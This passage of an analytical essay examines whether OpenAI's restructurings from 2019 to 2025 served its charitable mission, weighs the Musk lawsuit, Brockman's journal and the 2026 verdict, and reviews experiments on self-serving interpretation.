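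Defence contracts are the hardest case. Feldman and colleagues note that in 2024 OpenAI quietly deleted its ban on military uses of its technology. EMARKETER's *OpenAI moves to shape AI policy debate* reports that many consumers switched from ChatGPT to Claude in 2026 after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of Defense. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a boycott campaign, QuitGPT, that objects to OpenAI's close ties to American politics. The loss of customers shows that people disapproved of the contract, but it doesn't show that the contract broke the mission.

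OpenAI argues in general that democracies have an essential role in reducing AI's risks, and that governments need AI to defend their computer systems. That is persuasive for protecting a hospital's network but much less so for choosing targets, which is meant to help one group of people against another. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", but it didn't say whether harming some people counts as harming humanity. If only a catastrophe for the whole species counts, almost any weapon is acceptable. OpenAI would then be using a much stricter test for harm than for benefit, since it counts a chatbot that helps some people as a benefit to humanity.

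## Restructuring as service to the mission

OpenAI has rebuilt its corporate structure twice, in 2019 and 2025, and in between it announced a plan that it later partly abandoned. Each time it presented the change as something the mission required. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. To make AGI benefit everyone, OpenAI has to build frontier systems itself.
2. Those systems cost more than donors will give.
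3. Investors have the money but insist on certain terms.
4. So the mission requires a structure that offers those terms.

The conclusion follows only if the money helps the mission more than the investors' terms harm it. A free clinic could raise a lot of money by treating only rich patients, but nobody would think its mission required that. OpenAI has argued at length that it needs capital but has written much less about how the investors' terms could harm its mission.

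OpenAI has mostly taken for granted the first step, that its mission requires it to build AGI itself. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from OpenAI's lawyers to California's attorney general, at one point describes the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". That wording makes the first step true by definition, but the Charter's doesn't, because it also counts helping somebody else build AGI.

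### 2019: more money than donors would give

By its own account, OpenAI raised $137 million in cash as a charity, along with cloud computing credits and discounts worth at least $100 million. In 2019 it estimated that AGI would cost about $10 billion, more than 70 times that cash. The lawyers' letter adds that GPT-3, from 2020, used over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. It also puts GPT-3's cost in the billions of dollars, which is hard to believe, since OpenAI had raised only about $1.2 billion in cash by then. But costs were rising, and outsiders saw it too. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called Microsoft's first $1 billion "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need.

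The argument in 2019 therefore depended on the second step, which holds up well. Its one obvious gap is that OpenAI compares donors only with investors and leaves out governments, which have paid for physics laboratories on this scale.

The cap on returns made the investors' terms unusual. TechCrunch calculated that under the first investors' limit of 100 times their money, a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied. TechCrunch also reported worries that the company was "limited" in name only. OpenAI negotiated later caps separately with each investor. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits.

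OpenAI also limited investors' influence. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The charity's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In the same announcement, though, OpenAI treated the mission as fixed and the structure as a way to carry it out that could change, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

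### December 2024: what investors would accept

By late 2024, frontier AI was clearly expensive, and the argument had come to depend on its third step, about investors' terms. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion in what Hays described as the largest venture capital round in history. It wanted to raise more, and it said investors needed conventional equity, meaning ordinary shares.

Under OpenAI's plan, the capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and the charity would no longer control it. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the charity would own some of the shares and run programmes in health care, education and science.

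Investors' wish for ordinary shares explains why OpenAI proposed to issue them, but not why it proposed to end the charity's control, because a charity can control a company that issues ordinary shares. OpenAI's main reason for ending that control was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". In *Not for Private Gain*, Hedley and colleagues replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so helped the mission, but could not favour investors at the mission's expense.

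OpenAI had also helped to create the pressure it described by accepting money on condition that it restructure. Its lawyers then cited that condition as a reason to restructure. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would have to return $20 billion of a $40 billion round if it did not convert by the end of 2025. Investors in the $6.6 billion round could ask for their money back, with 10% interest, if OpenAI had not converted by October 2026. Hedley and colleagues asked whether the board had formally approved a funding round on those terms, and what it knew when it did.

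### May 2025: the investors stayed

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. Altman credited conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the change as following "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general.

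Investors stayed even though the nonprofit remained in charge of OpenAI, which suggests that they didn't need it to give up control. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". The Decoder (2025) reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion.

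This could mean that investors had never much minded the charity's control, in which case the third step was false for that half of the plan. It could also mean that they stayed because they expected the new kind of control to be weak. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that SoftBank's finance chief said "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's point of view, which fits either interpretation.

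Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers still said that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure. Obsolete contrasts this with an earlier Bloomberg report that the $6.6 billion round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since some investors may refuse while others offer more than a company wants to take. But if the round was oversubscribed, the refusals probably did not leave OpenAI short of money that year.

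OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, later wrote that the company had made several changes because of its talks with the attorneys general, and that OpenAI and the public "are better for them". If so, the December 2024 plan was not the best way to serve the mission, although OpenAI had presented it that way.

### October 2025: the new structure and the end of the cap

The recapitalisation, an exchange of old ownership interests for new shares, took effect on October 28, 2025. OpenAI says that at closing the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

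| | Company of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's power | Manages the company | None beyond its shares | Appoints the board; can block unsafe releases |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Cap not mentioned | Uncapped |
| Charity's stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion, by press reports | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Mission and profit | Mission first | Balanced | Mission alone on safety and security, otherwise balanced |

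*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) estimates that the reported $30 billion would have been between 9% and 19% of the company. In September 2025, Taylor promised the charity more than $100 billion in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025). Part of the increase came from the company's rising value and the rest from a larger share, so if the press reports were right, the charity did considerably better by waiting.

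The warrant entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be safer for the public.

In exchange, the charity lost its claim to profits above the caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that all holders now have ordinary shares, which grow in value together. Whether this was a good trade depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps allowed investors and employees a total of $1 trillion (an invented figure), ignoring the warrant and the charity's old 2%.

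| Total profit to distribute | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If the caps total *C* and profits total *V*, the charity gets *V* − *C* under the old arrangement and 0.26*V* under the new one. The two are equal when *V* is about 1.35 times *C*. The charity gains from the change if profits are lower than that, but loses more and more as they rise above it. In 2019 OpenAI expected success to bring in "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. The new arrangement is therefore better for the charity if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and much worse in the case OpenAI designed the cap for. However, the Foundation can now raise money from its shares instead of waiting for profits that may never come.

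Altman justified removing the cap by saying it made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many good AGI companies. This is an odd reason. If competition keeps profits down, no investor will reach the cap, so keeping it does no harm. If investors care about the cap, they must think they could reach it. OpenAI can answer that investors disliked the complexity as well as the limit, and its lawyers did complain that the old interests were not "easy-to-understand". But that complexity is as much a reason to simplify the cap as to remove it.

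Restructuring also removed an obstacle to raising money that came from an earlier investor's terms rather than from the charity. Fortune (2025) reported that the October agreement lifted a restriction dating from OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft.

### Shares and control

The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, but appoints the entire board. It holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the right to appoint and remove directors however many ordinary shares it owns. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records this arrangement.

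Press accounts have blurred the distinction. PYMNTS expected the charity to become the largest shareholder, but OpenAI had promised only that it would be a large one, and Microsoft ended up with a bigger stake. The Decoder wrote in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep "full control", but the right to appoint directors provides less than that. Inferring from the 26% stake that the Foundation has lost control is the opposite mistake, since it could sell most of its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

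The Foundation's control has limits. Under the 2019 structure, the charity managed the company through an entity it wholly owned. Now it chooses the people who manage the company, and it can stop a model's release through its Safety and Security Committee. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation has 26% of the votes, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes to remove a director it supported. That becomes easier if the company issues more shares and the Foundation's portion shrinks.

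### From precedence to balance

The biggest legal change was to the duties of the people running the company. Not For Private Gain (2025) quotes the capped-profit company's operating agreement, under which the company's duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In a public benefit corporation, OpenAI's lawyers wrote, directors "must balance three interests": the public benefit, the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the shareholders.

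In 2019, OpenAI wrote that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors received nothing. Under the operating agreement, a director who thought the merger would serve the mission had a duty to favour it, and the investors had given up any right to complain. A PBC director, by contrast, normally has to give the investors' loss some weight for its own sake, and might conclude that it outweighs a modest gain in safety.

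Choosing better directors would not solve this. Not For Private Gain points out that a director appointed by the charity has the same duty to balance as one appointed by investors. If the charity fired directors for putting profit first, their replacements would have the same duty and face the same facts.

However, OpenAI's directors must still "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, rather than balance it against other interests. The merger would presumably be such an issue, so a director could still vote for it without considering the investors' loss. But OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security". Testing whether a model can help build weapons clearly counts and setting the price of a subscription clearly doesn't, but lobbying against a safety law could go either way. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering such lobbying.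 The old agreement did not need a definition because it put the mission first in everything.

The change may matter less in practice than the legal language suggests. Even under the old agreement, directors could pursue profit as a means, and OpenAI had long argued that revenue pays for the mission. A director who believes that almost every profitable decision also serves the mission will make nearly the same decisions under either rule. The old duty constrained only directors who could recognise a conflict between profit and the mission, and the vaguer the mission, the harder such conflicts are to recognise. The change still removed a restraint, because a director who does see a conflict can now lawfully favour shareholders on anything outside safety and security.

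### The critics and OpenAI's replies

On April 11, 2025, while OpenAI still planned to end its nonprofit's control of the company, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the law professor Lawrence Lessig filed for them. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people who wanted to work for humanity rather than shareholders. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports OpenAI's reply that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", that the mission would stay the same, and that the public benefit corporation would have the same structure as Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked.

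That reply did not address the charge, which was about control. A charity can survive with its mission intact and still control nothing. The comparison with Anthropic is also weak, because Anthropic began as a company and had no controlling charity to give up. The judge declined to accept the brief, saying that it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before the court. A month later, OpenAI's own lawyers quoted the brief with approval in their letter to California, including its description of the 2019 structure as a "fundamental safeguard". By then both sides agreed that the 2019 structure had mattered, but they disagreed about whether the new one preserved what was important in it.

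One of the twelve, Todor Markov, went further in a sworn declaration, calling the Charter a "smoke screen" used to attract idealistic staff "while providing no real check on OpenAI's growth". Because he believed Altman had lied to employees about agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising the company, he thought Altman was probably lying about the Charter too. OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman.

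Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, so it is hard to dismiss him as self-interested. His inference is weak, though, since someone may lie about one thing and be sincere about another. His claim that the Charter provided no check doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity, and the December plan supported it, because OpenAI had proposed to end the charity's control without explaining what would then hold the company to the Charter.

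*Not for Private Gain*, published later the same month, had more than thirty signatories, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher, and Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, both economists. Its main charge was that OpenAI had offered competitive advantage as a reason to restructure, when the founders had deliberately accepted a structure with competitive disadvantages. OpenAI's lawyers answered that if it could not compete, AGI might end up with companies "that lack a charitable mission". That is a serious answer, but it fails if OpenAI has to become so much like those companies to beat them that it no longer matters to the public which of them wins.

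Hedley and colleagues also argued that no price could compensate the charity for losing control. They imagined a charity devoted to the safe use of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. OpenAI replied that its plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. That would be a good reply for a health or education charity, but when a charity's purpose is to make AGI go well, money is a poor substitute for a say in how the leading company builds it. The objection became much weaker when OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in control, and Not For Private Gain called the final outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to the mission.

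Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Obsolete that the first plan was not "just an interpretation of how to fulfill purpose" but "a change of purpose", for which a charity needs a court's permission. On her view, OpenAI could not defend the plan by saying it had not changed a word of the mission, because a reinterpretation can go so far that the law should treat it as a rewording.

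### What structure would the mission have forbidden?

OpenAI's reasoning excludes any structure that cannot raise enough money. From 2019 that included the charity its founders had set up, and from 2024 the capped-profit company they had added to it. The reasoning also seems to exclude selling OpenAI to an ordinary corporation, since the lawyers described AGI in the hands of such companies as the danger. But a company could meet that objection by copying the mission into its founding documents, as OpenAI planned for the PBC in December 2024. On this reasoning, the mission allows almost any structure that can raise enough money and has the mission written into it.

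OpenAI could also use the argument again. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI has written that it may eventually need trillions of dollars. If public investors refused to buy unless shareholders elected the directors, then by the same four steps, the mission would require the Foundation to give up its Class N shares. The agreement with California leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. There is no sign that OpenAI intends this, but the capital argument gives no reason against it.

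A better version of the argument would require OpenAI to choose, among the structures that raise enough money, the one that best protects the mission. The 2019 structure probably meets this condition, since investors put in more than $1.1 billion that year after agreeing to caps on their returns and to the mission taking precedence, and it is hard to see how a charity could have got much better terms. The December 2024 plan almost certainly does not meet it, because five months later investors accepted a structure in which the charity still appointed the board.

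The October 2025 restructuring is harder to judge. To justify it, OpenAI would have to show that investors would have refused a company that put the mission before profit in every decision, or one with higher profit caps instead of none. It has not published evidence on either point. OpenAI's case is supported by the fact that investors could easily have gone elsewhere. Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion without a charity controlling it, and most rivals offered ordinary shares. But investors had committed $6.6 billion to OpenAI in 2024 while the old duty was still in force, although they expected it to change.

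## Sincere reinterpretation, self-serving reading and pretext

OpenAI's argument that its mission requires investors' money was convenient for the people who stood to own shares. That doesn't make the argument dishonest or wrong. Three directors could vote for the same restructuring and give the same reason, that AGI costs more than donors will pay, but have arrived at that reason in quite different ways.

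One director has watched computing bills rise and concluded that donors would not pay enough, and would think so even without owning shares. This is sincere reinterpretation, in which evidence changes someone's view of what the mission requires. A second director owns shares, accepted the cost estimates quickly and never asked whether a government might pay instead. This is self-serving reading, in which someone believes a view because it is convenient, usually without noticing. A third director privately thinks donors would pay enough but wants the shares. This director uses the cost estimates as a pretext, offering others a reading that the director does not believe.

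Outsiders can't observe belief directly, but they can look for signs of it.

| Sign | Sincere | Self-serving | Pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Match the public reading | Match the public reading | Contradict it |
| Timing | View changes after new evidence | View changes after a new interest | Decision comes first, reason later |
| Willingness to bear a cost | Keeps the reading when it becomes expensive | Starts to doubt it | Drops it |
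| Reversed interests | Applies the same reading to a rival | Finds a reason why the rival is different | Says whatever suits the new position |

Private statements are the best evidence of a pretext, but they cannot distinguish a sincere reader from a self-serving one, since both believe what they say. The timing of a new reading and what the reader gives up by adopting it can distinguish them, but only when the evidence and the reader's interests favor different readings, and often they favor the same one. If the evidence that AGI is expensive arrives in the same summer as talk of shares, a sincere reader and a self-serving one will change their minds at the same time.

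### The talks of 2017

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the organisation, Altman and Brockman for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. The case made public an unusually large number of private emails, texts and notes, many of which OpenAI released itself.

OpenAI's founders had evidence before they changed their view of the nonprofit structure. On June 12, 2017, Sutskever reported that to be competitive, a laboratory now needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. On July 12 he estimated that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. The next day Brockman summarised a meeting at which Musk had said that a nonprofit was the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed.

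The evidence of urgency was less clear. Sutskever's plan for the following year included $12 million for equipment and up to $6 million for running costs. In November, Brockman estimated that OpenAI could need at most $150 million in 2018 and noted that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The founders had good reason to expect a funding problem eventually, but little reason to think they had to settle the corporate structure that autumn.

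Personal interests entered the talks almost immediately. Shivon Zilis, a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk seemed unwilling to negotiate on owning 50% to 60% of the new company. Musk also wanted to be chief executive, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to twelve or more. On September 15 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose.

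Five days later, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman, objecting that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", when OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. This reading of the mission cost OpenAI funding from Musk, who, by Brockman's notes, said he had supplied 70% of its cash. Nine minutes after the email, he replied that he would stop funding the organisation until the others had made a firm commitment to stay. The objection looks sincere because Sutskever and Brockman had also offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire, although they would have more power in a company Musk didn't control.

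In the same email, written years before anyone sued, Sutskever and Brockman confessed to a self-serving reading, admitting that they had let "the idea of financial return" drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. When someone's reasons change but their conclusion does not, those reasons probably did not produce the conclusion. Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, but they did not accuse him of deceit.

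Musk does badly on the test of reversed interests. In November 2015, before OpenAI's launch, he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. In 2017 he wanted a for-profit company under his own control. When those talks failed, he insisted on a commitment to the nonprofit, but within months he proposed moving OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. He later sued, demanding a return to the nonprofit. In Musk (2026), *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, he asked the court to unwind the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and hold OpenAI permanently to "open research". In 2016, however, he had accepted Sutskever's view that OpenAI need not share its science.

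Musk's court filing quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. Notes of a September 2017 call confirm the phrase, but they also show that in the same sentence he said this philanthropic endeavour would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something", that is, a company. A more generous account is that Musk honestly believed a for-profit OpenAI would be safe only with him in charge, though a self-serving reading of the mission would have led him to the same belief.

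In the same notice, Musk gave up any remedy for himself and asked that all the money go to OpenAI's charity. This is some evidence of sincerity, but it is limited because his own AI company competes with OpenAI and would probably have gained if a court had broken up OpenAI.

### Brockman's journal

Musk's best evidence of a pretext came from a private journal that Brockman kept in 2017. In January 2026 Musk's lawyers quoted parts of it in a court filing, and OpenAI responded with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The most important entries date from November 6, 2017, about seven weeks after the talks with Musk collapsed.

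According to OpenAI, Musk had by then asked Brockman and Sutskever, through Zilis, to commit to the nonprofit on his terms. He wanted two more board seats for himself, a promise that they would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation.

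Musk's lawyers presented this as worry about hiding a plan, but read with the lines that follow, it looks more like a decision not to make a promise. Brockman then drafted what they should tell Musk instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". Someone planning a lie would be unlikely to write down that it would be a lie and then draft a truthful alternative.

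Other lines are harder to explain away. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He predicted a nasty fight if they created a for-profit company, and wrote that Musk would "correctly" accuse them of hiding that they wanted one without him. "Correctly" is damaging because it means Brockman thought the accusation would be fair. OpenAI replies that the entry is about what would happen if they accepted Musk's terms and later went back on them, and that they never accepted the terms. It also says they had told Musk and his staff that they preferred a for-profit company. OpenAI is a party to the dispute, but its explanation fits the plan to speak only of "concerns".

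Later in the same notes, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Sixteen months later, OpenAI created a for-profit arm without Musk, but by then he had left and had told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI sent him its announcement in advance, and says his only request was to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company. Brockman's moral objection was to taking OpenAI from a founder who was still there, so he could drop it without inconsistency once Musk had gone, although doing so was certainly also convenient.

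Brockman's journal also shows an interest in money. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports from the trial that Brockman asked himself the title's question days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI left that entry out of its post, which was selective, as Musk's filing was. Brockman disclosed in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

Both a self-serving believer and a liar may want to be rich, so telling them apart requires asking what Brockman believed. The answer differs for two of his claims. The claim that a nonprofit could not raise enough money appears throughout his private notes, where he had no one to persuade. He ranked a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second among his options, ahead of quitting, which suggests that funding was a real obstacle rather than an excuse. His reading of the mission as requiring capital was therefore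 probably not a pretext, though it may well have been self-serving.

The assurances he gave Musk are more doubtful. If he told Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while believing what he wrote on November 6, that was close to a pretext. He was more careful in his surviving email to Musk of January 31, 2018. He wrote that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground, its "biggest tool". But he added that investors were much keener than donors and that Altman was working on a new way to raise funds, so an attentive reader could have foreseen a for-profit company.

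Altman's position is harder to judge because nothing like the journal exists for him. When Musk ended the 2017 talks, Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" According to Brockman's notes, Altman said in November that if the other two were not happy with the nonprofit, they should "figure out the b-corp", and that he held his own views weakly. A person can be enthusiastic about a structure and still be willing to give it up, but Musk could reasonably have taken the first statement as a firmer assurance than it was.

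### The January 2026 ruling

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused OpenAI's request to reject claims of breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment without a trial, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which quotes the ruling, reports that she wrote that Altman and Brockman had both given Musk assurances about the nonprofit in late 2017 and early 2018, and that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive".

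At that stage the court asks only whether a reasonable jury might side with the person suing, so the judge's words "could be read" are not a finding that Brockman had deceived anyone. The blog adds that the notes are open to other interpretations, some perhaps innocent. That follows from her wording, but she made no such finding. She also shortened Brockman's sentence. In her version, a statement of commitment would be "a lie", but he had written that it would turn out to have been one if they formed a company three months later.

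She had been similarly noncommittal about Musk's main claim when she declined to block the restructuring in 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up" and saw evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

The trial could have tested the accusation of deceit, but Musk dropped his fraud claims days before jury selection, leaving two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint (Fortune, 2026). Those two, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, did not require the jury to decide whether Brockman had believed what he told Musk.

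### What the verdict decided

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman about the "morally bankrupt" entry. Brockman and Altman attributed the break with Musk to his demand for control. They told the jury that when they refused, he stopped funding OpenAI, tried to absorb it into Tesla and finally left it for dead (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

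On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind the judge, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed both claims and the related claim against Microsoft. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether a charitable trust existed, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense.

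The deadline for the charitable trust claim was three years, and Musk filed in August 2024. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk's emails probably weakened his argument. In September 2017 he wrote that he might be "a fool" who was providing free funding for a startup, which is good evidence that his suspicion was sincere, but also that he had it well before 2023.

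Both sides overstated their positions after the verdict. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts", but the jury had made no finding about those stories. According to The Decoder (2026), Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. The court had not decided whether they stole it at all. Murray and Andhov (2026) more accurately called the verdict a statement "about timing, not purpose" in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

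The finding bears slightly on pretext. If Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue by about August 2021, OpenAI was not successfully hiding its commercial turn from him by that date. The finding is not evidence of what Brockman and Altman believed when they reassured him in 2017 and 2018.

Sources differ on the sums in the case. Musk's notice of remedies gives no total. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that OpenAI had tried to exclude four of Wazzan's opinions. The $150 billion in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) appears to be a less exact version of his figure. Reports from the trial put the donations themselves at $38 million, while earlier coverage of the lawsuit counted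 $44 million up to 2020.

Musk announced the day after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers had suggested that he would struggle, since when he should have known is a question of fact, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. The jury was advisory, which may complicate the appeal. Its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so Musk would have to appeal the judge's own decision. The result still seemed to stand in late November, when 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) described the Oakland case simply as one that Musk lost. That report is about a separate antitrust suit that his companies are due to take to trial against OpenAI in Texas in March 2027.

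### Experiments on self-serving interpretation

One can rarely prove that a particular person's reading was self-serving, because nobody knows what that person would have believed with different interests. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning participants' interests at random.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, 1997) reviews the best-known example of self-serving reading, a series of experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Students read the same case materials and played either the motorcyclist or the driver. They privately predicted the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy. They then bargained over a settlement for real money, at a small fraction of the stated amounts, and delay cost both sides money. In the first experiment, the students playing the motorcyclist predicted an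 award about $14,500 higher than their opponents did, and their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher.

A second experiment, with 94 pairs, varied only whether the students learned their roles before or after reading the file. Of the pairs who learned them before, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them after. The gap between the two students' predictions was also roughly a third as large when they learned their roles after reading. So the bias mostly arose while people were taking in the evidence. If the students had been posturing, learning their roles late should have made little difference, and the accuracy bonus gave them a reason to predict honestly. In a further experiment, asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining cut the failure rate from 35% to 4%.

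In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) studied another way people can hold a comfortable belief, which is to avoid finding out whether it is true. They paired students anonymously and let one of them choose how much both would receive. In the plain version, the chooser could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or give them both $5. Of 19 students, 14 chose the equal split. In another version, the choosers still saw that they would get $6 or $5, but did not know which option was better for the other person. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 14 of 32 did not. When the hidden payments were the same as in the plain version, only 6 of 16 chose the equal split.

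Many of the students therefore seem to have cared more about not looking unfair, even to themselves, than about a fair result. The samples were tiny, but the main finding has held up. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments of this kind, with more than 6,500 participants in total. About 40% avoided the free information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everybody received it.

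The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, Zachary Grossman (2014) found that 45% of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payments, 25% when they had to click either way, and only 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. In *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room*, Van der Weele, Kulisa, Kosfeld and Friebel (2014) failed to extend the result to people responding to someone who had already trusted them with money. Similar excuses made little difference to how much these people gave back.

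In *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber (2010) studied a problem closer to that of interpreting a vague text. Participants chose between a fairer option and one that paid them more but left the other person with a lottery ticket. They chose the selfish option more often when the odds of the lottery were unknown than when they were known, and they judged the unknown odds more favorably when it was in their interest to do so. The effect shrank when participants first had to take a position on such lotteries when they had nothing to gain.

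Later work casts some doubt on whether ambiguity is a better excuse than other kinds of uncertainty. Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2020), in *Ambiguity and excuse-driven behavior in charitable giving*, found that people used unknown odds as an excuse not to donate, but used known odds about as much. If this is right, any uncertainty can serve as an excuse, and making the odds precise would not remove it.

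### From students to founders

The participants in these experiments were mostly students playing for a few dollars. A founder with billions at stake has a stronger motive to interpret the evidence in their own favor, but also more time to think, more advisers and more to lose from a mistake. It isn't obvious whether the stronger motive outweighs these other differences.

Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a survey that asked union and school board presidents in Pennsylvania which districts they considered comparable to their own for setting teachers' pay. Average salaries were $711 higher in the unions' lists than in the boards' lists, at a time when annual raises were typically below 5%. Strikes were more common where the lists differed more. The presidents were experienced negotiators with a lot at stake, and "comparable" is a vague word like those in mission statements. However, the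 roles were not randomly assigned, so some presidents may have sought their posts because of views they already held.

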